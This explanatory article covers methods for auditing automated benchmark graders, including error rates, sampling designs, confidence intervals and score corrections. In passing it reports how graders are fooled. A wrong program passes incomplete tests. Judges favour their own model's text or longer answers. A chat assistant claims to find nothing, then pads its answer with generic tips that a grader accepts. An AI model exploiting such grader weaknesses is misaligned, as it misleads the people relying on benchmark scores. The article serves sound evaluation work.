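# Checking automated graders by hand: audit samples, error rates and acceptable thresholds in benchmark studies

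## What an automated grader gets wrong and how a manual audit finds out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for deciding whether each response passes. A model's score is usually the percentage of its responses that pass. People can grade the responses, but comparing a dozen models on a few thousand questions takes tens of thousands of verdicts, and expert time is expensive. Software therefore does most of the grading. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that one simple way of grading with a language model matched non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

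An automated grader is software that decides whether a response passes. Such software makes mistakes, and researchers usually measure how often through a manual audit. They regrade by hand some of the responses the software has graded, and count how often the two verdicts differ. The audit treats the human verdict as correct, after the people involved have settled any disagreements, and this verdict is called the reference label. The grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a response whose reference label is a fail, and a false rejection when it fails a response whose reference label is a pass.

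### String matches, test suites and LLM judges

The simplest automated grader is a string match. A program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with an answer key, either exactly or with allowances, such as ignoring spaces or small numerical differences. Errors arise when these allowances are too strict or too loose. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that failed the answer "96.12" because the key held 96.124991…. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with a looser tolerance of one part in ten thousand, and it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000.

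For programming tasks, the grader is normally a test suite, which runs the submitted program on chosen inputs and checks the results. A finite set of tests covers only part of what a program should do (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026), so a wrong program can pass. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) gives an example. The task was to maintain two lists of numbers and, on command, copy one onto the other. One submitted program instead made both names point to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. It passed all 16 selected tests because none of them copied a list, changed one of the two and then checked the other.

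An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the question, the response and grading instructions, often with a reference answer, and returns a verdict. It copes with varied wording far better than a string match does, but it sometimes accepts empty answers and rejects answers that plainly match the key. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gave its judge 100 empty answers, with instructions to reject incomplete ones, and the judge marked three of them correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the replacement. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given, which suggests that the judges were falling back on what they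 had learned in training. GPT-5 lost only about two points on the same questions, so the weakness varies widely between models.

A program usually converts a judge's written verdict into a pass or a fail by string matching. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the program looked for the word CORRECT. Since INCORRECT contains CORRECT, every response passed. The researchers caught the bug because the totals contradicted transcripts they had already read.

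Each type of grader tends to err in one direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of graders used in training language models. They found that string matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs, and LLM judges lean towards accepting. There are enough exceptions that Gupta and Joshi put more weight on what a grader checks and who built it than on its type.

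### Grader errors, item defects and chance

A benchmark score can also be wrong when the grader works as intended. An item defect is a fault in the question, answer key or tests that produces a wrong verdict even when the grader applies them correctly. Anthropic reports that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. In another benchmark, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grading required a higher one, which penalised models that followed the instructions.

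Item defects need a different repair, because changing a judge's instructions cannot correct a wrong answer key. They also make the audit's result depend on what the human graders are asked to do. Humans who apply a wrong key will agree with the automated grader, so the audit counts these defects as grader errors only if the humans judge for themselves whether each response is correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared a judge that used reference answers with people's own judgement of the facts, and found 5 false acceptances and 66 false rejections in 624 answers. Most of the false rejections came from incomplete reference answers, so a more complete key would have prevented them.

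When a test suite does the grading, grader errors are hard to distinguish from item defects, because the tests serve as both grader and key. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a bug report about a help message that left out one option. A fix that added the option to the printed message scored zero because the test also required the function to return the message as a string. That could equally be called a grader error or an item defect. It helps if auditors note, beside each disagreement, whether the grader misapplied the key or the key itself was wrong.

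Chance also affects scores. A model that would get half of all possible questions of a given kind right could easily score 47% or 53% on 200 of them. Adding questions reduces this uncertainty but doesn't correct for a grader that passes one wrong answer in ten. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) likewise explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that random error in medical tests balances out over repetitions but bias does not. Bias is most troublesome when it favours some models over others. In *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) list two well-known cases: LLM judges that give higher scores to text from the same model, and judges that give higher scores to longer answers whatever their quality.

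### The two-by-two table and the measures built on it

Suppose that auditors grade 200 responses by hand and find 100 correct and 100 wrong. The automated grader had passed 95 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Reference label: correct | Reference label: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 95 | 10 (false acceptances) | 105 |
| Grader fails | 5 (false rejections) | 90 | 95 |
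| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Four measures follow directly:

- Grader error rate = (false acceptances + false rejections) / all responses = (10 + 5) / 200 = 7.5%
- Percent agreement = responses with matching verdicts / all responses = (95 + 90) / 200 = 92.5%
- Sensitivity = correct responses that the grader passes / all correct responses = 95 / 100 = 95%
- Specificity = wrong responses that the grader fails / all wrong responses = 90 / 100 = 90%

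Sensitivity and specificity come from medicine, where researchers compare a new test with the best available diagnosis. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies these definitions to LLM judges, with the human label in place of the diagnosis. Together, the two measures show which way a grader errs. The error rate alone can't show this, because 15 false acceptances and no false rejections would also give 7.5%.

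Percent agreement has a different weakness. If 90% of responses are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with the reference labels 90% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "pass". In the table the reference labels pass 50% of responses and the grader passes 52.5%. By chance alone both would pass a response 0.50 × 0.525 = 26.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.50 × 0.475 = 23.75% of the time, which makes 50% in all. Then

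kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.925 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.85.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The grader that passes everything gets 0.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of responses. If the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, labels 180 correct responses and 20 wrong ones, agreement rises to 94.5% and kappa falls to 0.74. When nearly all labels are the same, kappa can become meaningless. In one part of *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), human annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but a version of kappa for three or more graders was 0.324, so the researchers set their quality bar on raw agreement.

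In safety benchmarks, a "positive" verdict often means "unsafe", which swaps false positives with false negatives and sensitivity with specificity. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, counts a violation as a positive, so its false negatives are violations that the judge missed. If "correct" in the table meant "safe" and "wrong" meant "unsafe", a safety paper would report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the reverse of the figures above. The error rate, agreement and kappa would stay the same. The term "false acceptance" avoids the confusion because it covers letting an unsafe response through under either convention.

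### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with the rubric, the written rule for what counts as a pass. The auditors should settle it before they grade any answers that count, because it determines how they treat borderline cases. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the LLM judge tended to fail answers that were consistent with the official answer but not specific enough, while human raters passed them. Unless the rubric says how specific an answer must be, nobody can tell whether the judge or the raters were wrong. The people and the grader must also be answering the same question. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the reference label recorded whether an answer repeated one planted false claim, but the judge had to flag any factual error. Reviewers checked 25 apparent false alarms and found that none was genuine; in 22 of them, the judge had caught a different real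 error. A practice round reveals such mismatches early. The annotators in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* graded a few shared items, discussed them and then discarded those labels, which kept the discussed answers out of the results.

Next the auditors draw the sample, at random if they want an error rate for the whole benchmark. In the invented example, reading only the failures would find all 5 false rejections but none of the 10 false acceptances. Correcting only those 5 errors would move the benchmark score from 52.5% to 55%, further from the true 50%. Reading only the passes is also misleading. Every response in that sample has passed, whether correct or wrong, so the grader's apparent sensitivity is 100% and its apparent specificity is zero. Pavlou and colleagues describe this problem in medicine, where it is called verification bias. Artificial test cases are also unrepresentative.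 Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection was certainly an error, but real models do not produce those variants at the same rates.

People auditing an automated grader should grade without seeing its verdicts. The best evidence for this is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), an experiment in which 410 annotators marked the themes in quotes from community discussions. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against those of unaided annotators on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions first. The annotators were crowdworkers and identifying themes takes interpretation, so the effect is probably smaller when an expert checks a number against a key. But it doesn't seem to be confined to crowdworkers.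 In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators with business school grading experience scored answers blind, and their scores correlated only moderately with the automated grader's, at 0.54. When they were then shown the automated grader's scores, they called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a person can reasonably accept a score they would not have given, but an audit that collected only the second would have looked far more reassuring.

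The experts in *RobustMAD* (2026) saw the judge's score and explanation and answered yes or no, because scoring each response blind on five scales was too laborious. *RobustMAD* acknowledges that blind scoring protects better against anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. An agreement rate from this design is probably best read as an upper limit.

The auditor also should not see which model wrote the response. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, so an auditor who expects good work from a famous model may grade its responses more leniently. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the annotator was fully blinded and did not see the judge's label, the judge's reasoning or which model was being tested.

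At least two people should label the audit sample, each without seeing the other's labels. With only one annotator, mistakes and personal interpretations of the rubric enter the reference labels unnoticed. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a second expert labelled part of the sample without seeing the labels from the first annotator or the LLM judge. How often two annotators disagree shows how clear the rubric is, and some researchers also judge the automated grader against that rate.

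The auditors then settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, such as a majority of three or a decision by a senior colleague. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used a majority of three with no tie-break, and reported the 2 items out of 478 on which all three annotators differed. Whoever decides should still not know the automated verdict, because it could influence the labels used to measure the grader's accuracy in the hardest cases.

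The auditors wait until this point to compare the two sets of verdicts and fill in the table. Some responses will have no clear verdict, because the grader crashed or the judge returned "unknown". Leaving them out makes the grader look better than it is. Xin notes that a checker which crashes on every input would then get credit for never accepting a wrong answer. Pavlou and colleagues recommend a separate row for unclear results, and a cautious calculation that counts each of them as an error.

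Human labels also contain errors. If the auditors mislabel 2 responses in 100, a perfect grader will show an error rate of 2%. Errors that the auditors and the grader share make the grader look more accurate than it is, because the audit records an agreement when both accept the same plausible but wrong proof. Many auditors recheck the disagreements, which is sensible but can only lower the grader's measured error rate and never finds the errors both made. Rechecking some of the agreements too would correct for this.

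The last step is to report all this, and medicine has a model for doing so. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should include. These include how the researchers established the true condition, whether the people who did so knew the test result, how the study handled unclear results, and the full cross table with a margin of uncertainty on each estimate. The table is the most important item for benchmark papers to include, because a reader can calculate every measure above from its four counts but can't tell from "92.5% agreement" alone whether a grader is too strict or too lenient.

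## Drawing the sample and estimating the error rate

The four counts in an audit table describe only the responses that people regraded, but readers of a benchmark want to know how the grader did on all the responses. A random sample makes it possible to estimate this because every response had a known chance of selection.

Suppose a grader has judged 10,000 responses and got 500 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. An auditor who draws 100 at random, with equal chances, will find 5 errors on average. The count will vary by chance, but about 97 samples in 100 will contain between 1 and 9 errors. This is true whichever responses the grader gets wrong, and whatever the reason, because neither affects which responses are drawn. The auditor can't rely on these figures for the first 100 responses in the file, which may all come from one topic or one model, or for 100 chosen because they stood out.

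The size of the benchmark makes little difference to the precision of the estimated error rate. An auditor learns almost as much from 100 responses out of a million as from 100 out of 10,000. Precision improves noticeably only when the sample is a large share of the benchmark.

### The Wilson interval

Five errors in 100 give an estimate of 5%, but a true rate of 3% or 9% could easily have produced the same count. Auditors therefore report a confidence interval, usually at 95%, which means that the method captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula, for an observed rate p in n responses, is

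p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 5 errors in 100 this gives 0.7% to 9.3%. The formula assumes that the estimate follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor approximation when the true error rate is close to zero, as auditors hope it is. With 2 errors in 100 the lower limit is −0.7%, which is impossible. With no errors the interval has no width, even though 100 responses can't prove that the grader is perfect.

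The Wilson interval, which the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids both problems. It keeps every true rate at which the observed count would be unsurprising. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formulas are

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²).

For 5 errors in 100:

- centre = (0.05 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.0666
- half-width = (1.96 / 1.0384) × √(0.000475 + 0.000096) = 0.0451
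- interval = 0.0666 ± 0.0451, or about 2.2% to 11.2%

The interval extends further above 5% than below it, as expected for a rate that cannot fall below zero. It is also so wide that 5 errors in an audit of 100 responses are consistent with both a grader that errs once in 45 responses and one that errs once in 9.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these formulas by simulation in *Position*, a paper on error bars for language-model benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range 0 to 1, generated 200 sets of results from each, and counted how often each interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval came close to its stated confidence, as did a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. The paper recommends either.

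That simulation averages over all accuracies, and the textbook formula does worse than average at the low error rates that matter for grader audits. For a true error rate of 5% and a sample of 100 responses, binomial probabilities put the textbook interval's coverage at about 88% and the Wilson interval's at about 97%. Some papers instead use the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, which runs from 1.6% to 11.3% for 5 errors in 100. Its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level, but Bowyer and colleagues consider the interval wider than necessary.

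None of these formulas applies to Cohen's kappa, because it is not a simple proportion. The F1 score isn't one either, and the same paper estimates its interval from all four counts of the two-by-two table. It adds one to each count, uses the results to draw a few thousand plausible sets of proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, calculates F1 for each set and reports the middle 95%. The same steps should work for kappa if the auditor has kept the four counts.

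### When the audit finds no errors

If n random responses contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. For 0 errors in 100 responses, the limit is about 3%.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 100 responses, this gives 3%, compared with the exact value of 2.95%.

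The upper limit of the Wilson interval for the same result is 3.7%. The two limits differ because the rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the two-sided Wilson interval allows 2.5% on each. Either is fine if the paper says which it used.

The n in the rule must count only the responses that could have contained the error. If an auditor finds no false acceptances in 100 responses, of which 40 were actually wrong, n is 40, and the upper limit on the share of wrong answers that the grader passes is about 3/40, or 7.5%.

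### How many responses to grade

Rearranging the textbook formula gives the sample size for a chosen margin d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For a margin of 2 percentage points at an expected error rate of 5%, n = 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 responses. The textbook formula is adequate for planning at this size because 23 errors in 456 responses give a Wilson interval of 3.4% to 7.5%, which is close to the intended width.

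Halving the margin of error quadruples the sample. At the same error rate, a margin of 1 point takes about 1,825 responses, while 3 points takes about 203. A higher expected error rate also requires a larger sample. If the grader errs 10% of the time, a margin of 2 points needs about 864 responses. Auditors don't know the rate beforehand, so they have to guess from a small pilot, and it is safer to guess high. At five minutes a response, 456 responses would take each of two annotators 38 hours.

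### Testing a limit set in advance

Often the auditor only needs to know whether the error rate is below a limit, which takes fewer responses than estimating the rate precisely. Suppose the limit is 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 random responses would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 responses can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With 58 responses the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

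A plan can also allow some errors. The auditor adds the chances of zero errors, one error and so on up to the number allowed, and chooses the smallest sample for which the total at a true rate of 5% is no more than 5%. Allowing one error takes 93 responses, and allowing two takes 124. Larger samples have an important advantage, which appears when the same sums are done for graders that are actually good:

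| Responses graded | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% | 5.0% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% | 5.0% |
| 208 | 5 | 98% | 76% | 4.9% |

All four plans are equally strict with a bad grader, but the smallest fails a grader with a 1% error rate nearly half the time, so failing it is weak evidence against a grader. One error in 59 responses fails the first plan, yet the Wilson interval for that result runs from 0.3% to 9.0%.

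The auditor has to choose the plan before grading. Suppose someone grades 59 responses, finds one error, continues to 93 in the hope of passing the second plan, and if necessary continues to 124 for the third. A grader with a true error rate of 5% would then have about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stages, instead of 5%. It is a worse mistake to rewrite a judge's instructions to fix the errors in the sample and then test the judge on the same sample. The new instructions were fitted to those responses, so the revised grader has to be tested on a new sample.

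Factories used this kind of test long before anyone graded language models. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, credits Harold Dodge and Harry Romig with popularising it, and says the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so inspectors tested a random sample from each lot and accepted or rejected the whole lot on the result. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality. Similarly, an auditor who finds no grading errors in 59 responses can say that the grader's error rate is probably below 5%, but has little idea whether it is 0.5% or 4%.

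Vandenbemden's *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* lists consumer's risk, producer's risk and lot tolerance percent defective among the concepts that Dodge and his colleagues developed at Bell Laboratories, where Dodge worked from 1917 to 1958. Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad lot, and producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. Lot tolerance percent defective is the defect rate that a plan should rarely accept. In the table above, the lot tolerance is 5% and the last column is the consumer's risk. The producer's risk for a grader with a 1% error rate is 45% under the first plan and 2% under the last.

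Inspectors sampled every lot because one good lot did not guarantee that the next would be good. A newly released model's responses are like a new lot, especially if they are longer or formatted differently than the responses in the audit.

Financial auditors face a similar decision when they check a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every large payment. They examine a sample of payments and count the deviations, which here are payments that no manager approved. Under the rules of the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, the sample size depends on three things: the tolerable rate of deviation, the likely rate, and the acceptable risk of trusting the control too much. The tolerable rate corresponds to the 5% limit for graders, and the risk to the 5% chance of passing a bad grader. People who audit graders are more likely to overlook the likely rate. An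 auditor who expects a grader to err 2% of the time and would tolerate 5% should not plan on 59 responses, because the grader would fail that test 70% of the time.

### Stratified samples and weights

*AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the regulator PCAOB, points out that careful design can achieve the same objective with a smaller sample. One such design is stratification, in which the auditor divides the responses into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. In a grader audit, it is natural to stratify by the grader's verdict, the model that wrote the response, and the topic.

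Stratifying by verdict ensures the sample has enough passes and enough fails. Because the auditor chooses how many of each to grade, the raw totals don't represent the benchmark, and each stratum's error rate must be weighted by its share of all responses. For example, if a grader passed 8,000 responses and failed 2,000, and the auditor grades 100 of each, the error rate among passes gets a weight of 0.8 and the error rate among fails gets 0.2.

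| Stratum | Share of benchmark | Graded by hand | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 80% | 100 | 4 (false acceptances) | 4% |
| Grader fails | 20% | 100 | 20 (false rejections) | 20% |

The raw error rate is 24/200 = 12%. The weighted rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%. Its standard error comes from squaring each weight, multiplying by p(1 − p)/n for that stratum, adding the results and taking the square root. The result is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 3.7% to 10.7%.

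Weighting changes sensitivity and specificity even more. In the raw counts, the grader passes 96 of 116 correct responses and fails 80 of 84 wrong ones, so it looks too strict, with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 95%. When the counts are scaled up to the full benchmark, it passes 7,680 of 8,080 correct responses and fails 1,600 of 1,920 wrong ones. Its sensitivity is then 95% and its specificity 83%, which means it is actually too lenient towards wrong answers. A benchmark score corrected with the unweighted figures would be based on the wrong error rates.

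Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, provides a real example, although the audit was of translations, not a grader. Three language models had produced 46,479 English translations of passages in Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Metzger ranked them by a rough risk score, took the 500 riskiest, and drew 500 at random from each of five larger strata, publishing the random seed so that others could repeat the draw. A panel of three LLM judges labelled the errors. Major errors appeared in 28.0% of the riskiest group and in 1.4% to 4.6% of the other groups. The raw rate over all 3,000 translations was 6.9%, and the weighted rate was 2.9%, with an interval of 2.3% to 3.5%.

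The riskiest group supplied 140 of the 207 major errors that the panel found, but by the weighted estimate it holds only about a tenth of the major errors in the full set, because the other strata are much larger. The labels came from language models, so the estimated rates depend on how good those models were as judges.

An auditor can stratify the sample by model or topic to check whether the grader makes more errors on some than on others. Each stratum then needs enough responses for its own error estimate. If the grader makes 5 errors in 100 responses from one model and 10 in 100 from another, the textbook 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points. Even with 200 hand-graded responses, that audit can't show whether the grader's error rate differs between the two models.

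Rare errors are even harder to measure. If one kind of error affects 1% of responses, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and an auditor needs 299 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Easy benchmarks cause the same difficulty because few responses are wrong. If only a tenth are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 wrong responses. A grader that correctly fails 18 of those 20 has an estimated specificity of 90%, with a Wilson interval of 70% to 97%.

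Stratifying by verdict helps only partly. Wrong responses are concentrated among the grader's fails, so drawing more fails adds wrong responses to the sample, but false acceptances occur only among the passes. If the grader has passed 9,000 responses and the auditor reads a random 100 of them, finding one more false acceptance raises the estimated total by 90. A better design divides the passes again by something that predicts errors, such as whether a second judge disagrees. The auditor can then read many of the suspicious passes and a smaller random sample of the others, and weight the two groups by their share of all passes.

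### Several responses to one question

The intervals so far treat responses as independent, but responses to the same question often aren't. If the answer key is wrong or the rubric omits an acceptable answer, the grader may make the same error on every model's response.

The usual interval for the grader's error rate on a fixed set of responses is valid however the errors cluster, provided the auditor drew individual responses at random from that set. When errors cluster by question, the interval is too narrow if the auditor drew questions and graded every response to each, or if the result is meant to apply to new questions.

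Survey statisticians account for correlated errors by calculating an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of responses, m is the number of responses per question and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same question. With 20 questions, 5 responses to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 responses estimate the error rate about as precisely as 33 independent ones would.

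The auditor can also estimate the effect from the data. Bowyer and colleagues give the standard formula for clustered results:

clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ).

Here N is the number of responses, y is 1 for a grader error and 0 otherwise, and ȳ is the mean of y, which is the error rate. The sum covers every pair of different responses to the same question, counting each pair in both orders. Suppose again that the audit covers 20 questions with 5 responses each and finds 5 errors. The simple standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 4.9 points if all 5 errors belong to one question and 1.9 points if they belong to five different questions.

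The correction works only with a fair number of questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the textbook interval fell short of its stated confidence level in small samples, with or without the correction. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate reached that level at every sample size they tried. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing many questions at random and grading one randomly chosen response to each.

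### Random and targeted samples in two audits

A targeted sample consists of responses that an auditor chose because they looked suspicious. Targeted sampling finds errors efficiently, but the share of errors in the sample depends on how well the auditor guessed which responses were wrong. For example, some audits of coding benchmarks begin with the tasks that strong models fail, and the proportion of faulty tasks among those may differ from the proportion in the whole benchmark.

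Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, used both kinds of sample and kept them separate. They studied a chat assistant that looks up passages from old conversations, and tested whether a filter could discard unhelpful passages before the model read them. A language model had graded 877 distinct requests, each consisting of a question and an answer. The researchers drew 100 of these at random, then added the five that the automated grading had left unresolved and 27 that strongly influenced the filter's cut-off. Some requests belonged to more than one group, so the total was 125. Two people graded them in shuffled order without knowing why each had been included, and settled their differences without seeing the automated verdicts.

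On the random sample, the settled human grades matched the automated ones in 92 of 99 definite comparisons. The 7 disagreements give an error rate of 7.1%, with a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 13.9%. Counting the one indefinite comparison as an error raises the rate to 8 in 100, with an interval of 4.1% to 15.0%. Among the added requests, the grades matched in only 14 of 21 definite comparisons. Pooling the two groups would have given an error rate of 11.7%, which is not a sound estimate for the 877 requests.

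The disagreements are clustered here as well, with five coming from answers to a single question. Each time, the model reported that the old conversations held nothing useful, then offered generic tips that included the expected answer. The automated grader passed these responses because they contained that answer, but the human graders failed them. The 877 requests came from only 75 questions, almost 12 per question. The interval of 3.5% to 13.9% is reasonable for those 877 verdicts, but the uncertainty for new questions is probably larger.

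Knight and colleagues used the targeted requests to check whether grader errors affected their conclusion that the main filter did very little. A handful of low-scoring passages that the grader had marked as helpful determined the filter's cut-off, so an error on one of them could matter more than many errors elsewhere. They replaced the automated grades with the human ones and recalculated the cut-off. In every version they tried, the main filter changed at most 2 of the 75 prompts compared with using no filter, so their conclusion held. A random sample of 100 would have contained too few of the passages that determined the cut-off to check this.

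In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample but read only part of it. They were training models to state how confident they are, and a language model had graded the answers. They sampled 500 of 10,000 graded answers to trivia questions. Of these, 286 exactly matched the reference answer or a listed alternative, and the researchers did not review them. They read the other 214 and agreed with the grader on 210. The remaining four were one clear error, two borderline cases and one "I don't know" that the grader had marked as incorrect.

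Xi and colleagues state that these 214 answers don't give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, because they read only answers that didn't exactly match the key. If the grader was right about all 286 exact matches, the overall rate would be at most 4 in 500, or 0.8%, with an interval of 0.3% to 2.0%. That is plausible, since a grader will rarely misjudge an answer identical to the key. But the key can be wrong, and the review found one defective reference answer. If they had also read a random 60 of the exact matches, they would have had a stratified sample. If all 60 had been right, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 5% for the error rate in that group, which adds at most 2.9 points to the overall rate.

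A separate check in the same paper needs more caution. The researchers sampled 200 graded answers, used string matching to flag 34 that looked wrong, and read those 34 plus 10 of the others. They found one true grading error and reported a grading accuracy of 99.5%, or 198 out of 199. That figure includes 156 answers that nobody read. The 10 unflagged answers they read were all graded correctly, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% among the unflagged answers. The real rate is almost certainly far lower, because most of the unread answers matched the key as text, but that evidence comes from the string matching rather than the manual audit.

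## How grader errors change benchmark scores, and how to correct for them

An audit produces an error rate, but people quote the benchmark's score. How far grader errors move that score depends on how many responses are actually correct.

The raw score is the share of responses that the grader passes. The true score is the share that pass under the reference labels. The grader passes correct responses at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrong responses at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. On average, then,

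raw score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones. The formula gives these raw scores:

| True score | Correct responses passed | Wrong responses passed | Raw score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
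| 20% | 18% | 24% | 42% | +22 points |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% | −6 points |

The raw score is too high for weak models, because they give the judge many wrong responses to accept. It is too low for strong models, because they give it many correct responses to reject. The two effects cancel when the true score is

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%.

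When a model's true accuracy is 75%, the raw score is exactly right even though the judge gets 15% of the responses wrong. An accurate score is therefore weak evidence of an accurate grader. The errors also shrink the differences between scores. If a developer improves a model's true accuracy from 50% to 90%, the raw score rises by 24 points instead of 40.

### Limits on the distortion

Subtracting the true score from both sides of the formula gives the bias:

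bias = (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity) − true score × (1 − sensitivity).

The first and second terms are false acceptances and false rejections, each as a share of all responses. The bias is the difference between these two shares, while the grader error rate is their sum. The bias therefore can't exceed the error rate in either direction, and it equals the error rate in size only when every error goes the same way. In the invented audit of 200 responses, with 10 false acceptances and 5 false rejections, the error rate was 7.5% but the score was only 2.5 percentage points too high.

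The error in the gap between two models' scores is the grader's bias for one minus its bias for the other, and it can't exceed the sum of the grader's error rates on the two models. If the grader errs on 5% of each model's responses, a raw lead of 12 points means a true lead of at least 2. A raw lead of 8 points could in principle be a true deficit of 2, but only if every error raised the score of the model with the higher raw score or lowered the score of the other.

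If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the gap just shrinks. Putting both models through the formula and subtracting gives

raw gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call the last factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The judge in the table has a J of 0.6, so it shrinks a 10-point lead to 6 points on average but keeps the models in the right order.

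Calculating these limits requires the grader's error rate on each model's responses. If auditors pool equal numbers of responses from ten models and find an error rate of 2%, the grader could still be wrong on 20% of one model's responses and none of the others'.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the first formula for the true score gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

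corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the grader in the invented audit, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90:

- A raw score of 62% becomes (0.62 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.52 / 0.85 = 61.2%.
- A raw score of 20% becomes (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.10 / 0.85 = 11.8%.

This grader's crossover is at 67%, so the first correction is tiny. The second is large because the weaker model gives so many wrong answers that they make up 44% of its passes.

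The correction matters most for rare behaviours. Suppose that a judge flags 3% of 10,000 responses as deceptive. It flags 90% of deceptive responses (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of honest ones unflagged (its specificity). The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 1.1%. About 114 responses are therefore deceptive, and the judge catches 102 of them but also flags 198 honest ones. The judge is wrong on only 2.1% of responses, but two thirds of its flags are false and the raw rate is more than double the true one.

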